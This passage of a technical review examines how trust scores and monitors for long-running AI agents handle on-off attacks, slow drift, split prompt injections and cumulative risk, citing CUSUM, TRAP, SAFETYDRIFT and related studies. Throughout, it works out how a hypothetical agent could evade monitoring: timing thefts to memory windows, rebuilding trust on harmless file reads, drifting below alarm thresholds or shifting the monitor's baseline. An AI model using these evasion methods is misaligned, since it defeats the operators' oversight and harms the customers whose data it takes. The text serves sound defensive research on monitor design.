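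They recommend setting β between γ₁ and γ₂, but their simulations don't follow this advice, and following it would have an odd effect. When conduct is getting worse, the total weight on history is β − γ₂. If γ₂ were larger than β, that weight would be negative, and of two agents that behaved equally badly today, the one with the better history would be trusted less.

Srivatsa and colleagues simulated a network of 1,024 computers in which some switched between good and bad behaviour every ten time units. They measured the burden on an attacker as the average amount by which its conduct exceeded the trust it received. This burden is zero if the attacker always gets exactly the trust its conduct deserves, and large if it has to behave well for a long time while the system still distrusts it. Under a simple rule that ignored history, the burden was close to zero. With TrustGuard, it rose with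 the length of the system's memory, in the ratio 0.63 to 1 to 3.02 for memories of 5, 10 and 15 periods.

An attacker that knows how far back the system's memory goes can time its cycle of good and bad behavior to match, because the system discards anything older. A longer memory would help, but storing every past rating for every participant takes space. TrustGuard therefore summarizes older behavior more coarsely, with the first summary covering one period, the next two, then four, and so on. Eight summaries, each a single number, cover 255 periods, which is enough for the two-day agent's whole run if each period were 20 actions long.

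Yan Sun, Zhu Han and colleagues proposed a different method in 2006, which adjusts the forgetting factor to the agent's current trust. In its simplest form, the forgetting factor for Beta totals is:

λ = 1 − p

where p is the current trust score. When trust is high, λ is close to zero, so the system quickly forgets the good conduct that earned it. When trust is low, λ is close to 1, and the system remembers the bad conduct for much longer.

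An agent that performs 100 acts in each period and has always behaved well has a score of 0.99. If it behaves badly throughout one period, the score falls to 0.02, because its earlier good acts then count for almost nothing. The score rises to 0.51 after one good period, 0.75 after two and 0.91 after three. A fixed forgetting factor can't produce both the sharp fall and the gradual recovery. With a factor of 0.01, trust would fall just as far but recover after a single good period, and with a factor of 0.98, one bad period would lower it only to about 0.98.

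### Attacks that never look like a change

Both methods work best against an agent that behaves badly for long enough to give a whole period a low score. The attacker in the AgentCap example commits one violation in every 80 actions, so if TrustGuard used periods of 80 actions, every period would contain exactly one. R and H would both be 0.9875 and D would be zero, so the attacker's trust would stay at 0.9875. Adaptive forgetting would barely react either, because the agent's conduct would be the same in every period.

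Ishmanov, Kim and Nam designed their method with this kind of attacker in mind. Ishmanov, Kim and Nam (2015), in *A Robust Trust Establishment Scheme for Wireless Sensor Networks*, measure how bad an agent's worst recent period was, which they call the weight of misbehaviour, w, and also the share of recent periods that contained any misbehaviour, which they call its frequency, f. If w is larger than f, trust is simply 1 − w. Otherwise, with the settings they tested, it is:

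trust = 0.7(1 − f) + 0.3(1 − w)

An agent that misbehaves in six periods out of ten, with 5 bad acts and 9 good ones in each of those six, has a weight of at most 0.36. If the system uses weight alone, the agent's trust is 0.64, which is above the paper's cut-off of 0.6. When the system also counts how often the agent misbehaves, trust falls to 0.47 and the system catches it.

Their simulations compared three attackers that misbehaved about the same amount in total. One misbehaved lightly in 60 percent of periods, another more heavily in 40 percent, and the last very heavily in 20 percent. The detection rates of two earlier methods varied widely across the three attackers and were very low for the frequent, light attacks. Ishmanov and colleagues' method had a more stable detection rate and did better than the other two methods against two of the three attackers.

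The method was also more prone than the earlier ones to accuse honest sensors, a problem that would be much worse for a long-running AI agent. With periods of 80 actions, the on-off attacker misbehaves once in every period and its trust falls to about 0.30, so the method catches it easily. But if the monitor wrongly flags 1 percent of an honest agent's actions, that agent gets at least one flag in 55 percent of its periods. With the settings from the on-off simulations, its trust would be below 0.6 about half the time. Ishmanov and colleagues allow for false alarms by letting an operator ignore misbehaviour below a chosen rate, but a rate high enough to excuse the honest agent's false alarms would also excuse the attacker's single violation per period.

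### Giving credit according to the stakes

An attacker loses nothing by behaving honestly during the file reads that restore its right to send money, because those reads offer nothing to steal. The miller in the bakery example used a milder version of this trick, earning trust on 50-kilogram orders and then cheating on a 100-kilogram order.

Raising the threshold for risky actions helps only a little. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate threshold for each of an agent's permissions, based on the permission's risk. If AgentCap required a score of 0.95 for large payments, an on-off attacker would need 190 normal actions between thefts instead of 79, but these could still all be file reads.

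Nipu and colleagues add a safeguard against agents that are agreeable but unreliable. Their system scores aspects of trust separately, such as whether an agent's claims are accurate and whether it keeps to its role, and a low score on a basic aspect blocks risky permissions even if the other scores are high. In their numerical study, an agent whose accuracy collapsed lost its permissions within a few interactions, even though it still looked cooperative. The safeguard is useful against an agent with a detectable fault, but an on-off attacker that is competent and accurate between thefts would pass every check most of the time.

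Their formula also leaves little room for a threshold on an agent's overall record to separate attackers from honest agents. If an agent passes a share ρ of its checks and each failure counts ω times as much as a success, its trust settles at ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)). With ω at 3, an attacker that fails one check in 80 settles at 0.963, while an honest agent with a false alarm rate of 1 percent settles at 0.971.

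A better solution is to make the credit for a good act depend on the harm the agent could have done with it. Suppose a $1,000 payment earns the full recovery rate of 0.01, and smaller payments earn proportionally less. An agent whose score has dropped to 0.56 then needs 79 correct payments of $1,000 to get back to 0.80, or 7,885 correct payments of $10. File reads earn practically nothing. The agent can't make large payments on its own while its score is low, so it has to earn the credit on payments that a person approves one by one. Recovery is slow for an agent whose job involves only $10 payments, but that agent doesn't need permission to send $1,000.

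An operator could also tie the amount an agent can put at risk to its record. For example, the largest payment an agent may make without approval could be 10 percent of the total it has paid correctly since its last confirmed violation. The agent could still steal $10,000, but only after handling $100,000 honestly, and its limit would then return to zero.

The same principle applies when the AI agent does the trusting. *The Long Con on the Web* (2026) studies websites that earn a coding agent's trust with helpful content and then get it to do something harmful. It also describes earlier work on tools that return harmless results until the agent relies on them. A site's twenty correct answers about a programming library are poor evidence that its installation command is safe, because a fraudulent site would have given the same answers.

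All of these defences work by making the next violation harder, so none of them helps when the first violation does all the harm. An agent needs to copy a customer database only once, so if it has permission at action 1, it makes no difference whether its trust would take 79 actions or 79,000 to recover. The operator has to prevent such an act beforehand, by withholding the permission or requiring a person's approval. Recovery rules are useful for violations that do little harm individually, such as a small overpayment or a skipped test, where the main danger is that the agent will repeat them.

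## Slow drift below the alarm threshold

In slow drift, an agent spreads its misbehaviour over many steps, each too mild for the monitor to flag. It can therefore avoid alarms, unlike an on-off attacker, which sets them off and then repairs its score. For example, a coding agent might copy two customer records into a log file each time it runs a command. A steep penalty doesn't help because no flag ever triggers it.

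### When a gradual decline leaves authority unchanged

Even when a monitoring system registers that an agent is getting worse, the agent may keep its authority if the decline is slow. Shihab and colleagues found this in their own policy, which they call TRAP (Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy). TRAP reads the agent's readiness at regular intervals and follows three rules:

- If readiness has fallen by more than 0.10 since the last reading, authority drops at once to the level that matches the new readiness.
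- If readiness is at least 0.05 above the top of the current level's range for three readings in a row, authority rises by one level.
- In all other cases, authority stays the same.

Suppose an agent has a readiness of 0.60, which corresponds to level 3. If readiness falls to 0.30 in one interval, TRAP cuts the agent to level 1. If it instead falls by 0.03 in each of ten intervals, it also ends at 0.30. But no single fall is larger than 0.10, so the agent keeps level 3 for as long as its readiness stays low.

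Shihab and colleagues simulated 100 traces, each a series of 100 readings of trust, stability and risk. Conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which moves authority one level up or down after three consecutive readings beyond the current range. They counted how many of the 20 intervals of poor conditions the agent spent with more authority than its readiness justified.

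| How the decline arrived | TRAP | Symmetric rule | Authority never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 0.8 | 9.8 | 19.9 |
| Over 5 intervals | 18.9 | 10.1 | 19.1 |
| Over 10 intervals | 18.2 | 10.3 | 17.9 |
| Over 20 intervals | 15.9 | 9.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP did far better than the symmetric rule after a sudden decline. After a gradual decline of the same size, it did about as badly as leaving authority unchanged. It lowered authority in only 4 of the 300 gradual traces, and each happened to include one fall of more than 0.10. The figure for the slowest decline was lower only because readiness took longer to drop below the agent's level.

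Shihab and colleagues suggest adding a trigger that depends on how low readiness is, but they have not tested one. A trigger as slow as the symmetric rule would presumably still leave excess authority for about half of the bad period. Cutting authority whenever readiness is below the current range would remove the excess by definition. But an agent whose readiness is near the edge of a range would then lose authority because of random noise and need three good readings to get it back.

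The simulation involved no real agent, and its authority levels carry no permissions. It measured excess authority against TRAP's own readiness score, not against harm. Trust also fell as conditions got worse, which made the monitor's job easier than it would be in practice. If an agent drifts without being flagged, most update rules raise its trust score, so a trigger for low readiness might never fire.

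### Identical agents with different authority

Because TRAP holds authority steady in so many cases, an agent's authority level depends on its past as well as its present condition. Shihab and colleagues report an example from an earlier study in which two agents had the same trust (0.68), stability (0.76) and risk (0.16), and therefore the same readiness (0.536), yet one was at level 0 and the other at level 3. The same three-level gap appeared at all 50 conditions the study tested.

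Part of that gap would close with time. With a readiness of 0.536, the agent at level 0 qualifies for promotion, and under TRAP's rules it would reach level 2 within six more readings. It would stay there, because promotion from level 2 requires a readiness of 0.55. The other agent would stay at level 3, and an agent that had declined slowly from level 4 would still be at level 4. A drifting agent can therefore keep authority that it earned when it was more trustworthy.

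### Adding up small suspicions

A monitor can catch some slow drift if it gives each action a suspicion score instead of only deciding whether to flag it. It can then add up scores that are individually too low to matter. The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection. After an action with suspicion score s, the monitor updates a running total g:

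g' = max(0, g + s − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold h. The allowance k is slightly higher than the average score of an honest action, so honest work tends to bring the total back down to zero.

Suppose honest actions score 0.08 on average, k is 0.10, h is 2, and the monitor separately flags any action that scores at least 0.50. Five actions then score 0.05, 0.30, 0.25, 0.02 and 0.40. None is flagged, but the totals after each action are 0, 0.20, 0.35, 0.27 and 0.57, and the last is more than a quarter of the way to an alarm. An agent that scores 0.30 every time sets off the alarm at its tenth action, and one that always scores 0.12 sets it off at its hundredth.

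The total cannot go below zero, so an agent cannot store up credit as it can under Beta totals. Without this floor, 1,000 honest actions would bring the total to −20. An agent that then began to score 0.30 could take 110 actions before the alarm instead of 10.

### How much an agent can do without an alarm

CUSUM puts a limit on what a drifting agent can get away with. Each update leaves the total at or above g + s − k. If the total starts at zero, then after T actions:

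g ≥ (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) − kT

If there has been no alarm, g is still below h, so:

s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T < kT + h

For the two-day agent, the limit is 5,000 × 0.10 + 2, or 502. Honest work uses about 400 of that, which leaves 102 for misbehaviour. If each stolen customer record adds 0.01 to an action's score, the agent can steal just under 10,200 records in two days. If the flag at 0.50 were the only check, the agent could steal 41 records with every action, or 205,000 in total. CUSUM prevents about 95 percent of that theft, but losing 10,200 records would still be a serious leak.

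The same limit holds for any stretch of the session. For instance, any ten actions in a row must have a combined score below 3. The limit therefore also applies to on-off attacks if the agent is trying to avoid every alarm.

But the limit is on suspicion, so it limits harm only as far as the scores reflect that harm. If the monitor scores a theft as normal, the theft doesn't count towards the limit. An agent can also make room for more suspicious actions by making the rest of its work look unusually innocent. Engineers who protect physical systems test their detectors with this sort of attacker in mind. For example, *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) analyses the effect of "zero-alarm attacks" on a system that uses CUSUM.

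In practice, an agent would struggle to use its whole allowance, because it can't see its scores. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) points out that measurements are partly random, so an attacker can control the running total only on average. A careful attacker sets its own limit below h and alternates between attacking and waiting for the total to fall.

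### Choosing k and h

In a long session, k matters much more than h, because the limit includes k once per action but h only once. Raising k from 0.10 to 0.12 would let the two-day agent steal another 10,000 records, while doubling h from 2 to 4 would let it steal another 200. An operator who gets too many false alarms should therefore usually try raising h first.

A higher h also delays real alarms. Engineers measure both effects by the average run length, which the statistics software company SAS defines as the expected number of samples before an alarm. It should be long when nothing is wrong and short after a change. The table uses a standard approximation to show how the average run length varies with h. In the table, k is 0.5, and k, h and the rise in suspicion are all in standard deviations of an honest agent's scores. The approximation assumes that scores are independent and follow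 a bell curve.

| h | Honest actions per false alarm | Actions to detect a rise of 1 | Actions to detect a rise of 0.5 | Actions to detect a rise of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 340 | 8 | 27 | 77 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 | 38 | 142 |
| 10 | 141,000 | 20 | 125 | 2,070 |

SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a calculator for quality engineers, uses k = 0.5 and h = 5 by default. With those settings, an honest agent running for two days would set off about five false alarms. Raising h to 10 would cut this to about one honest session in 28 having a false alarm, and would add only ten actions to the time needed to detect a large rise. This fits the general result, repeated in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025), that detection delay grows at most in proportion to the threshold.

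With h at 10, a small rise of a quarter of a standard deviation takes about 2,070 actions to detect, or 20 hours of the two-day agent's work. A strict limit on false alarms therefore helps the most patient attackers, as the smart-grid paper also warns.

Real suspicion scores are unlikely to follow a bell curve, and high scores often come in clusters, so setting h from data is safer. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, records the highest total in each of a set of healthy runs, then sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of those runs would exceed it. This controls the number of false alarms per session, which is what an operator notices. The healthy runs need to be about as long as the sessions the operator will monitor, because a longer run has more chances to reach a high total.

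### Accumulation needs time

Dubey tested CUSUM on 2,823 runs of real agents from three frameworks. The monitor learns from healthy runs to predict the agent's next step, including its text, choice of tool and any errors. CUSUM then adds up the prediction errors. In about 1,000 of the runs, Dubey deliberately introduced a failure, such as a loop, a series of tool errors or a change of goal.

CUSUM's advantage over a simpler detector with no memory grew the longer the run continued after the failure began. CUSUM detected 9 percentage points more failures when the run continued for three steps or fewer, 14 points more with four to eight steps, and 40 points more with nine or more. The failures were mostly ordinary malfunctions, not attempts to evade a monitor, but the pattern is encouraging for a session of 5,000 actions.

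The monitor caught between 66 and 86 percent of abrupt goal changes in four of the five datasets that contained them, but no monitor of this kind that Dubey tried caught a slow change of goal. When an agent changes slowly, each step is easy to predict from the ones before it, so the monitor has little prediction error to add up.

### Baselines that an agent can shift

Any monitor that learns what is normal from an agent's recent behaviour can also miss slow drift. Suppose the monitor updates its estimate of the agent's normal score after every action, with a weight of 1 percent on the newest score, and keeps k at 0.02 above that estimate. The agent starts at the honest average of 0.08 and raises its score by 0.0002 per action. The estimate never falls more than 0.02 behind the score, so the score never exceeds k and the running total stays at zero.

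After 2,000 actions, the agent can steal 40 records per action with a score of 0.48, just under the level for a flag. The agent has raised k, so the limit of kT + h no longer protects anyone. If k had been fixed at 0.10, the same drift would have set off the alarm after about 240 actions, when the agent's score was still below 0.13.

To catch slow drift, the monitor should measure it from a baseline the agent cannot change. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) compares each turn of a conversation with the user's stated aim at the start. This works as long as the aim stays the same. If a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in the morning and move a database in the afternoon, the measured drift would be large but harmless. For such sessions, the operator could take the baseline from earlier sessions of similar work that passed an audit.

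Those earlier sessions should also use the same model. Dubey fitted a monitor to agents running on one small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to agents doing matched tasks on another, Llama 3.1 8B. The monitor wrongly raised an alarm in 75 percent of healthy runs and did no better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o mini. The unchanged rules detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues on a second model and 1 of 18 on a third. An operator who upgrades an agent's model therefore needs a new baseline built from runs known to be honest.

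The monitor's scoring can also drift, for instance when a vendor updates the model that judges the actions. *Who Drifted* (2026) detects this by regularly giving the judge a fixed set of anchor items. If their scores change, the judge has changed. The method raised false alarms in about 3 percent of tests in which nothing had drifted. A common alternative, which compares a window of recent scores with the baseline after every observation, raised false alarms in 67 to 75 percent of such tests. It doesn't correct for repeated testing, so it eventually raises an alarm by chance.

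### Hostile instructions spread through a session

An outside attacker can also use slow drift, by splitting a prompt injection across several places. One file might contain an instruction to push the agent's work to another server when the task is done. A later file might give the server's address, and another might add an instruction to include a file of passwords. *Amplify, Don't Create* (Corll, 2026) tested whether CUSUM can catch such attacks when a detector misses every piece.

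The detector scored each piece of text and flagged those that reached 0.50. Corll set k to the median score for harmless text, about 0.43. Corll added four hostile instructions to each of several agent runs and the same number of harmless insertions to each of several others, then measured how much the insertions raised each run's highest CUSUM total.

In tasks that used Git, a tool for sharing code, the hostile instructions tended to raise the total more than harmless insertions did. The result was 0.708, where 1 means every attack raised the total more than every harmless set of insertions, and 0.5 is chance. Using only the highest single score in each run gave 0.417, no better than chance, so the difference came from accumulation. In a wider set of tasks, such as downloading files and shopping, the result was 0.167, so the harmless insertions usually raised the total more.

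The failure came from the detector, which gave nearly everything in the wider set a score of around 0.42, whether hostile or not. The hostile text added nothing to the total, and no value of k between 0.25 and 0.50 would have helped. Corll concludes that accumulation can only amplify an existing difference between hostile and harmless text.

The Git figure of 0.708 could easily be luck, because it comes from comparing only four attacks, drawn from three tasks, with six sets of harmless insertions. Two of those sets raised the total more than three of the attacks did. Corll warns that running more models on the same three tasks would not add independent evidence. The explanation for the failure is more certain because it follows from the formula, in which a score below k can only lower the total.

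A setting that works for short runs may also fail in long ones. If k is set at the median of an honest agent's scores, about half the scores are above it, so the total doesn't steadily fall back toward zero. Over 5,000 actions, it could rise high enough to set off a false alarm.

A better detector may therefore help more than a better way of accumulating its scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compares the two on a related task, detecting when a language model starts to make things up. A better score for each token, or fragment of text, cut the average detection delay by 12.9 tokens. Accumulating the scores with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5.

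### Risk levels that only rise

Some harmful sequences consist entirely of normal steps. An agent may have a good reason to read customer emails and a good reason to send a summary to an outside address, but together these actions could leak private data. Adding up suspicion scores doesn't help when neither step is suspicious.

*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) records the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The recorded data sensitivity and tool power cannot fall during a session. Twelve rules turn these facts into one of five risk levels, from safe to violated. For example, a session counts as violated if the agent has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

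The monitor uses past sessions of the same type to estimate how likely an agent at each level is to reach a violation soon. In research and communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest level had an 85 percent chance of a violation within five steps. In system administration and debugging, the chance was below 5 percent at every level.

Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 traces of Claude Sonnet working on 40 simulated tasks and kept 72 for testing. The monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and falsely flagged 11.8 percent of safe traces. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent and had a false positive rate of 38.2 percent.

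However, the labels and the monitor assign risk in the same way. Fixed rules based on the tool and the file decide about 85 percent of steps, and a language model decides the rest. The test therefore shows how well the monitor predicts its own later classification rather than real leaks. An agent that removes every private detail before sending an email still counts as a violator, because the rules don't depend on the email's content. The comparison with the language model judge is also unfair, because the monitor shares the labels' definition of a violation and the judge had no access to it.

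The type of task also nearly determines whether a trace ends in a violation. All 100 research-and-communication traces did, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling traces. Only 6 of the other 157 did. A rule that flagged every research-and-communication and data-handling trace, and no others, would catch 96.8 percent of all violations, with false positives in 11.7 percent of safe traces. This is about as good as the monitor, without watching the agent.

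Levels that only rise still make sense for recording exposure, such as the passwords an agent has read. They are less useful for deciding how far to trust an agent in a long session. In Dhodapkar and Pishori's model, every agent eventually reaches a violation if it keeps working. An agent at the level just below a violation has a 7 percent chance of committing one at each step, so it would almost certainly do so within 100 steps. The traces had at most 25 steps, but over 5,000 actions most agents would reach the top of the scale, and the levels would no longer distinguish between them.

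### Other monitors that keep a running total

*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence that a monitor benefits from remembering the session. Their monitor uses a small neural network that updates a summary of the session at each step and estimates the risk of the next action. Two people independently reviewed the labels for each step, so the test depends less on the monitor's own rules.

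On held-out traces from SafetyDrift, DreamGuard caught 96.3 percent of hazardous sessions with 3.7 percent false positives, though the close link between task type and outcome probably made this easier. On another benchmark, Lin and colleagues removed the part of the network that carries memory from step to step. Detection rose from 77 to 100 percent, but false positives rose from 10 to 74 percent. In this test, memory helped mainly by preventing false alarms.

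DreamGuard did not transfer well to every new setting. On AgentDojo, with the same thresholds, it raised false alarms in 29.4 percent of safe sessions. Few sessions are hostile in normal use, so at that rate nearly all of its alarms would be false.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FINHARNESS*, use a simpler total to protect agents that do financial work. They add up the risk scores of the last five steps and call in a stronger model to judge the next action if the sum is above 1.0. In their main example, a fraudulent request scores 0.22 at every step, so the sum reaches 1.10 at the fifth. A fraud that scored 0.20 at every step would never go above the threshold, because the sum of any five steps would be only 1.00.

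In a test with 107 attacks and 107 harmless cases, the full system cut the share of successful attacks from 38.3 to 15.0 percent and approved almost as many harmless requests as before. The running total seems to have contributed little to this. It sent 19.8 percent of the steps in attacks to the stronger model and 20.3 percent of the steps in harmless cases, so it hardly distinguished between them. When Jia and colleagues sent every step to the stronger model, successful attacks fell further, to 8.4 percent. The total's main benefit was a lower cost, because it cut calls to the stronger model from 646 to 138.

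Session length can also make a monitor look better than it is. Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack had three user turns and every comparison conversation had one, so counting turns separated them perfectly. A running total has more chances to rise in a longer session, so it could do well on such data without detecting anything harmful.

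Mishra and colleagues therefore trained their own monitor on conversations of equal length. It scored 0.919 (0.5 is chance) on 972 other conversations, all with three user turns and human-written attacks. Qwen3Guard, an existing safety model that reads the whole conversation, scored 0.997. Reading the whole session may work better than keeping a running total when the session is short enough, but reading 5,000 actions is much harder than reading three turns.

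### Limits on the total harm

When an operator can count the harm directly, they can cap it with a fixed limit that doesn't depend on suspicion scores. If the coding agent needs at most 200 customer records for its tests, the database can refuse to supply more. The agent can then steal at most 200 records, however normal each request looks, rather than the roughly 10,200 it could steal under the CUSUM settings above. The limit should apply to the whole project, or the agent could get another 200 records after each restart.

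Checks on the finished work can also find an error that built up gradually. Dubey recalculated the totals that agents reported, using the tool results they had received. This check caught 60 percent of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. On the same runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 54 percent of failures and raised false alarms in 17 percent of healthy runs.

Many kinds of harm are hard to count or recalculate. An agent might slightly weaken a company's tests with each change, or leave a series of small security flaws in the code. If every step looks normal to the monitor, neither a running total nor a fixed limit will reveal the problem, but random audits still can.
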